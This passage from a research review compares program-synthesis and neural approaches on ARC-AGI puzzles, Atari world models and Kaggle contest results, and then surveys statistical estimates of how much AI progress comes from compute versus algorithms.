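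On Comp-I, the search runs 8,192 copies for 100 steps each, or about 820,000 gradient steps per problem. Someone who already had the 20 operations written as code could try every pair in about 400 tests. The interpreter had to discover its operations from examples, and its vocabulary allows about 69 billion four-token programs, so gradients clearly help it search. But the search uses a lot of compute relative to the size of the problem, and Macfarlane and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck.

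They also tested the interpreter on a much richer domain, the list-processing language from DeepCoder. Their version has 15 operations, such as sort, filter and sum, and 19 small functions that the operations can use, such as "add 1" or "greater than 0". One program sorts the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, adds 1 to each number, keeps those above 3 and sums them to get 15. Five tests each withheld something from training. In one, training programs had up to four lines and test programs had five. Of the other four, one combined groups of operations that training had kept apart, one reversed the groups' usual order, one put a familiar operation into new combinations, and one gave a familiar operation new functions to work with.

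The interpreter was trained only on inputs and outputs, yet it did about as well as ExeDec, which trains on the correct programs, and clearly beat an ordinary network that writes programs. This is impressive because most real data come without the program that produced them.

The interpreter's advantage over the latent program network was much less clear than in the three custom tests. It did better with longer programs and new combinations of operations, but the older network did better when the test reversed the order of operations or extended an operation to new uses. Macfarlane and colleagues had designed the custom tests to expose particular failures in existing methods, which may explain why the gap was so wide there. The interpreter needs only a few examples for each new task, but it trained on 11.6 million tasks, so it is a poor example of learning from little data.

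DeepCoder's language also offers only fixed functions such as "add 1", which avoids the interpreter's trouble with variable parameters. With the same approach, a domain with hundreds of possible values for a parameter might need hundreds of tokens, one for each value.

The interpreter complicates the argument over whether AI needs program synthesis, because both sides could cite it as evidence if it succeeds on a large scale. It infers an explicit sequence of discrete steps and checks it against examples, as Ndea wants a system to do. But gradient descent finds the steps, and a neural network determines what each step does.

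### Splitting a problem into small programs

Another way to make long programs easier to find is to write many short ones. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used this approach to predict what happens next in Atari video games. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames and had it write hundreds of small Python rules, such as one under which a player who touches a skull dies. Each rule gives probabilities for the next state of the game, and the system multiplies them:

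```
P(next state) is proportional to the product over rules of P_rule(next state)^weight
```

A rule that doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability, which leaves the product unchanged. The system uses gradient-based fitting to find the weights that best explain the recording, and drops rules whose weight falls below 0.01. A planner then uses the remaining rules to simulate the game and choose actions.

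Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared this system with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two players' points.

| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO after 100,000 steps of play | −21 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, which writes one large program | −17 | 0 |
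| PoE-World, after a short recording and at most 3,000 steps | −12.3 | 100 |

PoE-World learned from far less play than PPO, although it still lost badly at Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes only after at least 100 correct actions, it was the only method that collected the key in the first room. It also collected the key on a rearranged map it had not seen, but it was not reliable on either map. Piriyakulkij and colleagues counted repeated planning runs as part of training, and in a separate count five of nine attempts succeeded on the original map and four of nine on the new one.

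WorldCoder is the most informative baseline, since it also has a language model write programs. WorldCoder and PoE-World had the same planner and $20 of model use per run, so the main difference was that WorldCoder's model wrote a single program and PoE-World's wrote many small ones. For Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, whereas PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines. Splitting the problem helped, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that neural networks can also divide their work this way, so the result is stronger evidence for splitting than for programs.

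People also did much of the preparation. PoE-World receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds rather than the screen image. The list comes from a detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. They also wrote helper code for checking contact between objects. GPT-4o's training data probably included a great deal about Montezuma's Revenge, although the same model scored no points when it played the game directly.

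*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) proposes a way to get the symbols without such repairs. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, first picks out the relevant objects and properties in a handful of labelled pictures. The system uses these as primitives in a small language built for that task, which also includes functions that call the vision model. It then searches for the most probable program among those that best separate the positive pictures from the negative ones. The exact program depends on the vision model's judgements, so an error in perception can make a correct rule fail on the examples.

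Hocquette, now at Ndea, and Andrew Cropper split the examples instead of the program. With the facts and rules of *Relational decomposition for program synthesis*, inserting a letter at position 3 of a list takes only three short rules, against at least eight steps in the usual representation. They ran the same search program, Popper, on both representations, which isolates the effect of the change. With an hour per task on a single processor core, its accuracy was as follows:

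| Domain | Whole examples, best of three representations | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional ARC puzzles | 0% | 69% |
| ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles | 0% | 22% |
| List functions | 14% | 52% |
| Text transformations | 79% | 71% |

Popper has no pre-training and learns each task from 2 to 10 examples. On ARC-AGI-1 it used only general concepts such as addition, position and the grid's height, and beat ARGA, which has 15 operations designed for these puzzles and scored 12%. But BEN, another specialised system, scored 25% in ten minutes, against Popper's 20%. Without its hand-written function for finding objects, BEN scored 6%, so most of its score depended on that function.

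Hocquette and Cropper's experiment shows that representation can determine whether a search succeeds. They ran no neural baseline, so it does not show whether a neural network would have done better on the same examples.

Splitting a task into steps can also go wrong. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studied systems with two networks, a planner that proposes an intermediate result and a solver that writes code to reach it. To turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4, a program can subtract 2 from each number, keep the positive ones and double them. The first step should give 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. If the planner proposes 7, 0, 2, 3, −1 instead, ordinary training barely penalises it because three of the five numbers are right. But no single operation can produce that list, because the two 1s would have to turn into different numbers.

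Zenkner and colleagues trained one planner only to imitate the intermediate steps of reference programs. They gave another the same training plus a reward for proposing steps that were easy for the solver. Both used the same solver, data and search. The imitating planner matched the reference steps more often, but its solver wrote the correct code less often. On two list-processing domains, the rewarded planner solved more tasks overall, including tasks that needed longer programs than those in training. The gain also held for a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights. In a text domain where the order of steps is fixed, the two planners did equally well.

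In a further test, the solver received the correct reference steps and still failed on some tasks that the feedback-trained planner solved. Fewer than 2% of the planner's solutions to those tasks matched the reference program. The best way to split a problem therefore depends on the system that solves the parts. This matters for Ndea's planned library, since pieces taken from human-written programs may suit human programmers better than they suit Ndea's search.

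People wrote the languages in all three domains, and the method still needs reference programs for training. When trained on the reward alone, the planner began making useless proposals and solved under 20% of tasks.

### How the gains change with scale

A lead in a small experiment matters little to Ndea if it disappears with more compute. Macfarlane and Bonnet ran the clearest test of whether such a lead lasts. They trained a latent program network with 178 million weights for two days on Google's AI chips, then compared it with test-time training on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles at five levels of compute.

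| Arithmetic operations at test time | Latent program network | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^11 | 7.75% | 5.85% |
| 2 × 10^12 | 10.25% | 7.35% |
| 2 × 10^13 | 15.25% | 13.50% |
| 2 × 10^14 | 15.50% | 16.00% |
| 2 × 10^15 | 15.50% | 15.25% |

The network's lead disappeared once both methods had about a thousand times the smallest compute budget. The half-point difference at that level amounts to two of the 400 puzzles. On puzzles similar to the training data, the network kept a lead of around 20 points throughout, so more compute closed the gap only on unfamiliar puzzles, the kind that matter most to Chollet. Both methods also stopped improving at around 15%, which suggests that more compute at test time would no longer help either. Macfarlane and Bonnet blame the narrow range of programs in their training data.

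Compute had the opposite effect in the study by Li and colleagues. When they shrank their system to meet a contest's compute limit, it wrote a few hundred programs per puzzle instead of 20,000, and induction solved 14% of the public evaluation puzzles instead of 38%. Transduction, or direct prediction, also lost some of its extra processing but fell only from 43% to 32.25%. On the contest's hidden puzzles, the small version solved 4% by induction and 18% by transduction. Li and colleagues conclude that better guidance for program search would bring large gains. Without it, their approach favours teams with enough compute to generate more programs.

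Li and colleagues found that adding hand-written programs soon stopped helping, while generating more practice puzzles from the same programs kept improving the score. Better puzzles also helped: when GPT-4 wrote the puzzle descriptions instead of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, induction, the program synthesis method, rose from 11.07% to 18.78%, while transduction rose only from 13.50% to 15.25%. Program synthesis therefore gained more than transduction from a stronger model made by a large laboratory, which is awkward for a company hoping to do without one.

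In Pong, PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World. That is modest for a simulated game but would be a serious burden for a robot or a chemistry laboratory. The case for learning programs is strongest where observations are hard to collect and the rules are simple enough to write down.

Nearly all of these domains guarantee that short rules exist. Li and colleagues made their practice puzzles by running Python functions, the interpreter's tasks come from operations on sequences, and Atari games are themselves programs. The experiments can therefore show that a method finds short rules from few examples and combines them in new ways, but not that most problems worth solving have short rules, a claim that theory also leaves open. The text transformations that Hocquette and Cropper used are a partial exception, because they came from examples people had posted on online forums.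 On that data, a representation designed for text beat their more general one.

The size of the neural baselines also limits the conclusions. The networks that failed at Comp-I had trained only on single operations, so their failure to combine them is unsurprising. Li and Webb's experiments on symbolic mechanisms suggest that more varied data might have taught them to do so. A useful follow-up would add combinations to the training data until in-context learning matched the interpreter, to measure how much data the interpreter's discrete steps save. Even a large saving would not establish general ability, since a system can learn list operations from very little data and still be unable to learn what a face looks like.

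## ARC-AGI results with and without a cap on compute

Every team in the ARC Prize contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gets the same hardware and running time. The large laboratories work on the same kinds of puzzle without these limits. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of how well new methods work with little compute and what greater spending can achieve. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the contests limit only the compute that a finished system uses, not the compute used to train it.

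### What wins under the cap

A contest entry has twelve hours to solve 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, an average of three minutes each, on four Nvidia L4 chips without internet access (Nguyen and Trinh, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026). Half the puzzles are semi-private and used for the live leaderboard, while the rest are private and decide the prizes.

Nguyen and Trinh calculated that a strong open model can write about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per test grid in that time. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has used 138,000 tokens on a single puzzle, according to ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest.

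Program search won the early contests. The best entries in 2020 mostly searched for programs in a domain-specific language, and scores then rose slowly for several years, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). In 2024 the best private score on ARC-AGI-1 jumped from 33% to 55.5%, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that the vast majority of that year's participants used neural networks. A team called the ARChitects took first prize with 53.5%, using a language model that wrote answer grids directly after test-time training on each puzzle's examples.

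The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53%. NVARC followed the ARChitects' design, and the version it released works as follows:

1. For each puzzle, the system trains a small add-on to its network using 128 variants of the example pairs. These combine the eight ways of rotating and reflecting a grid with 16 ways of recolouring it.
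2. It shows the network the test input in 16 such variants.
3. The network writes an output grid for each variant, cell by cell. The system follows every continuation as long as the probability of the grid so far stays above 0.2, so at most four finished grids can survive per variant.
4. The system converts the surviving grids back to the original orientation and colours, and asks the network how likely each one is under eight fresh variants.
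5. It submits the two grids that came up most often and that the network considers most likely.

NVARC can check an answer by rotating and recolouring the puzzle, since a correct answer should still fit and a lucky guess usually won't. An inductive solver can run its program on the examples, and this check partly serves the same purpose. NVARC, however, searches over answer grids without producing an explicit rule.

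NVARC relied mainly on its training data, 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. NVIDIA explains that long reasoning would not fit into the contest's running time, so the team did the reasoning beforehand, while making the puzzles, and trained a small model to recognise and adapt patterns. The cap therefore rewarded shifting compute to puzzle-making and training, which the contest doesn't count.

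Teams that searched for programs did much worse in 2025. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) describes a method close to Ndea's published plan, in which a neural network guides a program search and keeps learning from what the search finds. The method beat search without learning when both had the same number of attempts, but it solved none of the private puzzles. Barbadillo's fifth-place score of 6.53% must have come from another method.

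Trelis reports a similarly disappointing result in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. Its team spent three months training models to write Python for ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set. The team had started from SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own search attempts and had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles.

The same kind of search does better with a stronger model than the contest hardware can run. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the loop behind Berman's 29.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The loop asks xAI's Grok-4 for 30 sets of instructions, revises the best five one by one, and then has the model write five more from the best attempts pooled, at about $30 a puzzle. The released version of NVARC averages 28.96% on the same set. Its small network thus roughly matched a frontier model in a search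 loop, at about 1/150 of the running cost. This is some of the better evidence that ideas can matter more than compute in these contests, though the winning method was not program synthesis.

### Very small networks

Some of the 2025 paper prizes also went to systems that need little training compute. One of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million weights, compared with about 4 billion for NVARC's main model. It keeps a current answer and a scratch memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the memory several times and then uses it to correct the answer. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's winning entry used components based on the model.

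CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 weights, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Like Ndea's symbolic descent, it aims for the shortest possible description of the puzzle, but it does this by adjusting a network with ordinary gradient descent. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

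Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

All three systems support the view that researchers can achieve a lot with very little data and hardware, but none scores above 8% on the harder benchmark, whose puzzles combine several rules.

### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest is the last to use ARC-AGI-2. The target is 85% within the Kaggle limits, but according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the top score will win the grand prize even if no entry reaches the target. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the announcement of the winners for 4 December.

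Entrants' papers were due on 8 November. The most informative is by Nguyen and Trinh, who report 189 runs on the contest hardware. These are some of their semi-private scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| NVARC as released | 28.96% (mean of 4 runs) |
| NVARC with more training on real puzzles and better scheduling | 33.06% (mean of 5 runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, two long attempts per test grid | 26.81% |
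| Qwen3.8-27B, further trained, with a new procedure for using its time | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, cut down to fit the chips, with a program checker | 56.67% |

The Qwen models are open reasoning models. The third and fourth rows are close to a controlled comparison of ideas and compute. ARC Prize had tested the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B with no time limit, and it scored 42.36% at $0.45 a puzzle. The cap lowered the model's score by about 16 points, and a better procedure recovered the full loss.

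Most of that gain came from how the system budgets its tokens. It makes one long attempt at every test grid before it starts a second attempt at any of them. The first attempt needs to be long because an attempt that runs out of tokens is rarely right (8% of the time in one test). But giving both attempts 88,000 tokens cut the score to 18.89%, because many grids got no answer. Further training made little measurable difference to the accuracy of a single attempt.

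Writing and checking programs also helped. After each answer, the system prompts the model to express the same rule as a Python function and runs it on the examples. In tests on public puzzles without a time limit, a single attempt scored 38.47%. Using the program as a second answer raised the score to 48.47%, nearly as much as a second full attempt did (49.86%). Programs took only 4.5% of the tokens in a later version. However, 22% of the programs that reproduced every example gave the wrong output for the test grid.

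When the system asked for the program in a separate request, the model had to reread everything it had written. This took 1.8 of the twelve hours, and the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%.

Better models also account for much of the improvement, as the last row of the table shows. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token. Nguyen and Trinh removed more than 40% of its specialised sub-networks, which freed enough memory to work on many more puzzles at once. They did not train the model, and the cap excludes what its maker spent on training.

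Their 56.67% is not directly comparable with NVARC's winning 24.03%, which came from the private set. They had no private scores when they wrote.

*ARCANA* (2026) claims a success for program synthesis with a very small network, reporting 32.5% under the contest limits with 48 million weights. However, it lists the rival system NVARC as running on LongT5, whereas the released version runs on a Qwen model, and this mismatch raises doubts about the paper. The score deserves little weight until ARC Prize confirms it on hidden puzzles.

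### AlexNot, a search without a neural network

The cheapest program searcher among the 2026 entries uses no neural network at all. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built AlexNot to see how far symbolic methods could go by themselves. It combines three parts, one for each phrase of the title:

- *Compression* sets the goal. AlexNot prefers programs that are short and make few errors on the examples, much as the minimum description length principle recommends.
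- *Search* is evolutionary, so the system varies promising programs and keeps the better results.
- *Pattern-matching* guides the search. Explicit rules look for basic notions such as movement, counting and sameness, and steer the search towards programs that use them.

The matchers do the job that Ndea's 2025 plan gave to a neural network. AlexNot also keeps a weighted range of possible answers instead of a single best one, which suits a contest that allows two attempts.

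AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle and cost $0.000035, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, but the comparison favors AlexNot. Anyone can study the public puzzles but not the private ones, and people who write matchers by hand may unintentionally tailor them to the puzzles they can see.

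AlexNot's combined entry with NVARC gives a better idea of its strength on hidden puzzles. The entry scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 2.6 points (about three puzzles) above NVARC's average. AlexNot gets through all 240 puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves NVARC almost the full twelve hours. If AlexNot solved 13% of the hidden puzzles and its successes were unrelated to NVARC's, it would have added about nine points. Either it solves a smaller share of hidden puzzles than of public ones, or it mostly solves puzzles that NVARC also solves, or some of its guesses displaced right answers from NVARC.

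The whole gain could also be luck. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of one NVARC configuration had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so NVARC alone might do as well as the combination in roughly one run out of ten. They also got the same score, 31.53%, from one run of NVARC after ten hours of extra training on real puzzles, without any program search.

More compute probably wouldn't help AlexNot much. The contest would have let it search more than 100 times longer, but Case and Danger gave that time to NVARC instead. AlexNot is more likely limited by the concepts its language and matchers can express, the problem Chollet foresaw in 2019. Even so, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* offers some support for combining methods. On 60 public puzzles, a language model solved two and an evolutionary search solved four more.

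Case and Danger present AlexNot as proof that symbolic reasoning can use little compute and be easy to inspect, but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. A second version recovers differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. This is a harder test of short models than clean grids, and it is closer to the scientific uses Ndea has in mind.

### Frontier models without a cap

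At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 without an outside harness was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. By mid-2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62, according to *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026). That is 28 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's best capped score, at 68 times NVARC's cost per puzzle. In the same comparison, Imbue's evolutionary loop, which has Gemini 3.1 Pro write and improve code, reached 95.1% at $8.71.

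Scores have risen most sharply on ARC-AGI-3, the game-based version. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI at the launch on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's benchmark paper later gave 0.50% as the best AI score at launch. *Schema* (September 2026) cites an ARC Prize estimate of about 20% on the public games for models of Anthropic's Fable class. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

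The two figures come from different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry over as the game goes on. This figure is fairer for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own model. They preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. This figure better indicates what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools.

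ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

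Better memory raised the score at every level and lowered the cost. At maximum effort, it added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. With better memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, so it hardly needed deliberate reasoning. Memory limited this model's performance on these games more than thinking time did.

The high scores also reflect efficient play. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in action efficiency. But people are still far cheaper than the model. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed, while the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game.

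### What could have produced the jump

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the spring at a cost of $8,900. Astra's best Standard run cost three times as much and scored about 250 times higher, so spending more when the model runs does not explain the jump. Most of the change must have come from training or from how the model manages its memory.

ARC Prize's analysis covers Astra's behaviour and costs, but not its size, the compute used to train it, its training data mix, or whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. Without these facts, outsiders can only judge which explanations are plausible.

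A bigger model trained on more data might know more and learn faster. The published scores don't rule this out, but they don't isolate the effect of scale either.

Puzzle games suit reinforcement learning because they have fixed rules and a clear win, so a laboratory can score millions of attempts automatically. The games also offer the exact feedback that reasoning models need, and the laboratory could supply the background knowledge by making many games of its own.

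Models had already learned the format of the earlier benchmarks in training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize thought this knowledge was helping models on the first two versions of the benchmark, but couldn't tell by how much, or whether developers had trained them on similar tasks deliberately.

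Practice on similar-looking tasks doesn't always improve performance on the real ones, however. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, with checks that the rules behaved differently from one another, and added them to NVARC's training data alongside real puzzles. The resulting model scored 28.61%, no better than NVARC as released. In another experiment, training on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs raised accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs from 5.8% to 61.7%, but the number of test grids solved on real puzzles fell from nine to eight out of 47. If practice on imitation games did produce Astra's score, OpenAI must have made better imitations or trained a model that generalises better from them.

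New ideas may also explain the jump. The memory features are the one visible example, but OpenAI may also have found better ways to train a model to explore or keep notes. If so, the jump would be evidence for an insight bottleneck, though the insight would have come from a company with enormous compute.

### Two readings of the jump

On one reading, general training overtook specialised search systems within months. Specialised agents led in summer 2025, when the best scored 12.58% on three hidden games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. When the full benchmark was released the following March, every frontier model still scored below 1%. Symbolica's program-writing harness then reached 36% on the public games. About half a year later, Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with only a minimal harness. Tufa Labs, whose small code-writing agent won the first contest milestone,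 credited better base models and the ability to process images, not hand-built tools. ARC Prize adds that hand-built tools made the agent worse.

On the other reading, the gains came from adding program writing and checking to language models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes the saturation of the first two benchmarks largely to scaffolding around the models. *VISTA* (2026) reports that existing approaches to ARC-AGI-3 mostly rely on program synthesis. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that recorded positions, rules and planned moves almost like code. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened.

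ARC Prize presents this shorthand as a main finding of its analysis. The finding fits the thesis of Ndea, which Chollet and Knoop also run, and both reviewed a draft of the analysis. The finding may be sound, but nobody has published a test of how much the shorthand contributed to the score.

The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Test | If general training did it | If program writing and checking did it |
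|---|---|---|
| Take away code tools and symbolic notes | A strong model loses little | The score falls sharply |
| Put the same harness around each new model | It removes a shrinking share of failures | It keeps removing a similar share |
| Try a new kind of task that is hard to write as code | Newer models still improve quickly | Progress slows |
| Compare a new bare model with last year's model in a harness | The new model usually wins | The harness often wins |

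The available evidence is mixed. Symbolica's harness cut the failures of three successive models on ARC-AGI-2 by about a third, as expected if program checking explains the gains. But Astra's two headline scores came from harnesses that did not let it run code, which favours general training as the explanation. The results for Qwen3.8-27B fall in between. It wrote no Python in 344 attempts unless asked, and still solved almost half of the public test grids. Checked programs then added a few points.

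*VISTA*'s harness has the model work from images, on the grounds that explicit programs may become hard to write as environments become more visually complex. Such environments would be a useful case for the third test. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has exact rules, so the benchmark can't show how a program-writing agent would perform without them.

The first test is the most interesting because Astra writes its notes in shorthand. Nothing executes the notes, so they are programs only in the broad sense that made Chollet's explanation of o3 hard to test. ARC Prize could rerun the Standard harness with the notes restricted to ordinary prose of the same length. If the score dropped from 62.7% to around 20%, the symbolic notation would account for much of Astra's performance. If the score barely changed, the notation would be a by-product of Astra's training.

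## Statistical studies of compute and new ideas as causes of AI progress

Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into training a single model such as GPT-6 Astra, so statistical studies pool many models over many years. Researchers estimate how much capability would have improved from added compute alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods.

Growth in compute is easier to measure than the contribution of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held for five more years, the largest training runs would need nearly five times their present share of the world's chips, so growth in training compute will probably have to slow.

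### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Suppose a model trained in early 2024 needed 30 units of compute to score 60% on a test, and a model trained in early 2025 reached 60% with 10 units. The compute needed for that score fell to a third, so algorithmic progress was threefold in a year.

Suppose the developer also used 4.5 times as much compute on its best model in 2025 as in 2024. With the older methods, matching that model would have taken 13.5 times the 2024 compute (3 × 4.5). Researchers call this 13.5-fold increase the growth in effective compute. The threefold gain from better methods is about 1.6 doublings and the 4.5-fold gain from extra compute is about 2.2, so better methods account for 42% of the growth and extra compute for 58%.

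Models released a year apart rarely reach exactly the same score, so researchers fit trends to many models. The score they choose as the target affects the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study of image recognition, found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network had fallen 44-fold. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, warns that with a harder target, almost all the gain would have been credited to algorithms, because early networks might need enormous compute to reach it. With an easier target, much more of the gain would have been credited to compute.

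### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The study usually cited is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and other researchers. They assumed that better methods multiply the effective size of a model and of its training data by a fixed factor each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. They also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate much higher or lower.

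Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then fitted a simple formula:

```
capability = k x ln(training compute) + b
```

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Their average estimate was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

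Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data account for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.25 units imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But the result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of progress of fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

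The fastest estimates concern catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can reach a level that somebody else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, fits a line for each capability level to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold.

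| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training stage, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the following year |

Estimates of yearly progress based on short intervals can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times. Ho describes this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also explains that small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Some catch-up progress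 therefore depends on scaling done by others, but estimates usually omit the teacher's compute.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought it reasonable that the cost of reaching benchmark scores falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but considered that rate too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Catch-up rates therefore suggest that small laboratories can soon afford last year's capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one could get ahead.

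Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He doubts that new algorithms account for most of it. Tenfold yearly progress over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data explain much of the gap, and developers spend billions of dollars on data. An estimate of "algorithmic progress" therefore includes gains from buying data as well as from new ideas, which makes it weaker evidence that new ideas are the bottleneck.

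### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gains from new ideas may also depend on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using experiments instead of historical data. They trained small networks, replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute the networts needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

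Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that the advantage is 77-fold at compute levels typical of 2017 and 352-fold at those typical of 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, against the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies. Measured in doublings, 88% of the gain they account for comes from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. The gains from both changes grow with compute. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues put the decade's algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute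 to hardware.

On this account, better algorithms have mainly helped laboratories with a lot of compute. A small laboratory may also fail to recognize an important idea, because one that would matter enormously at scale can look ordinary in a small test.

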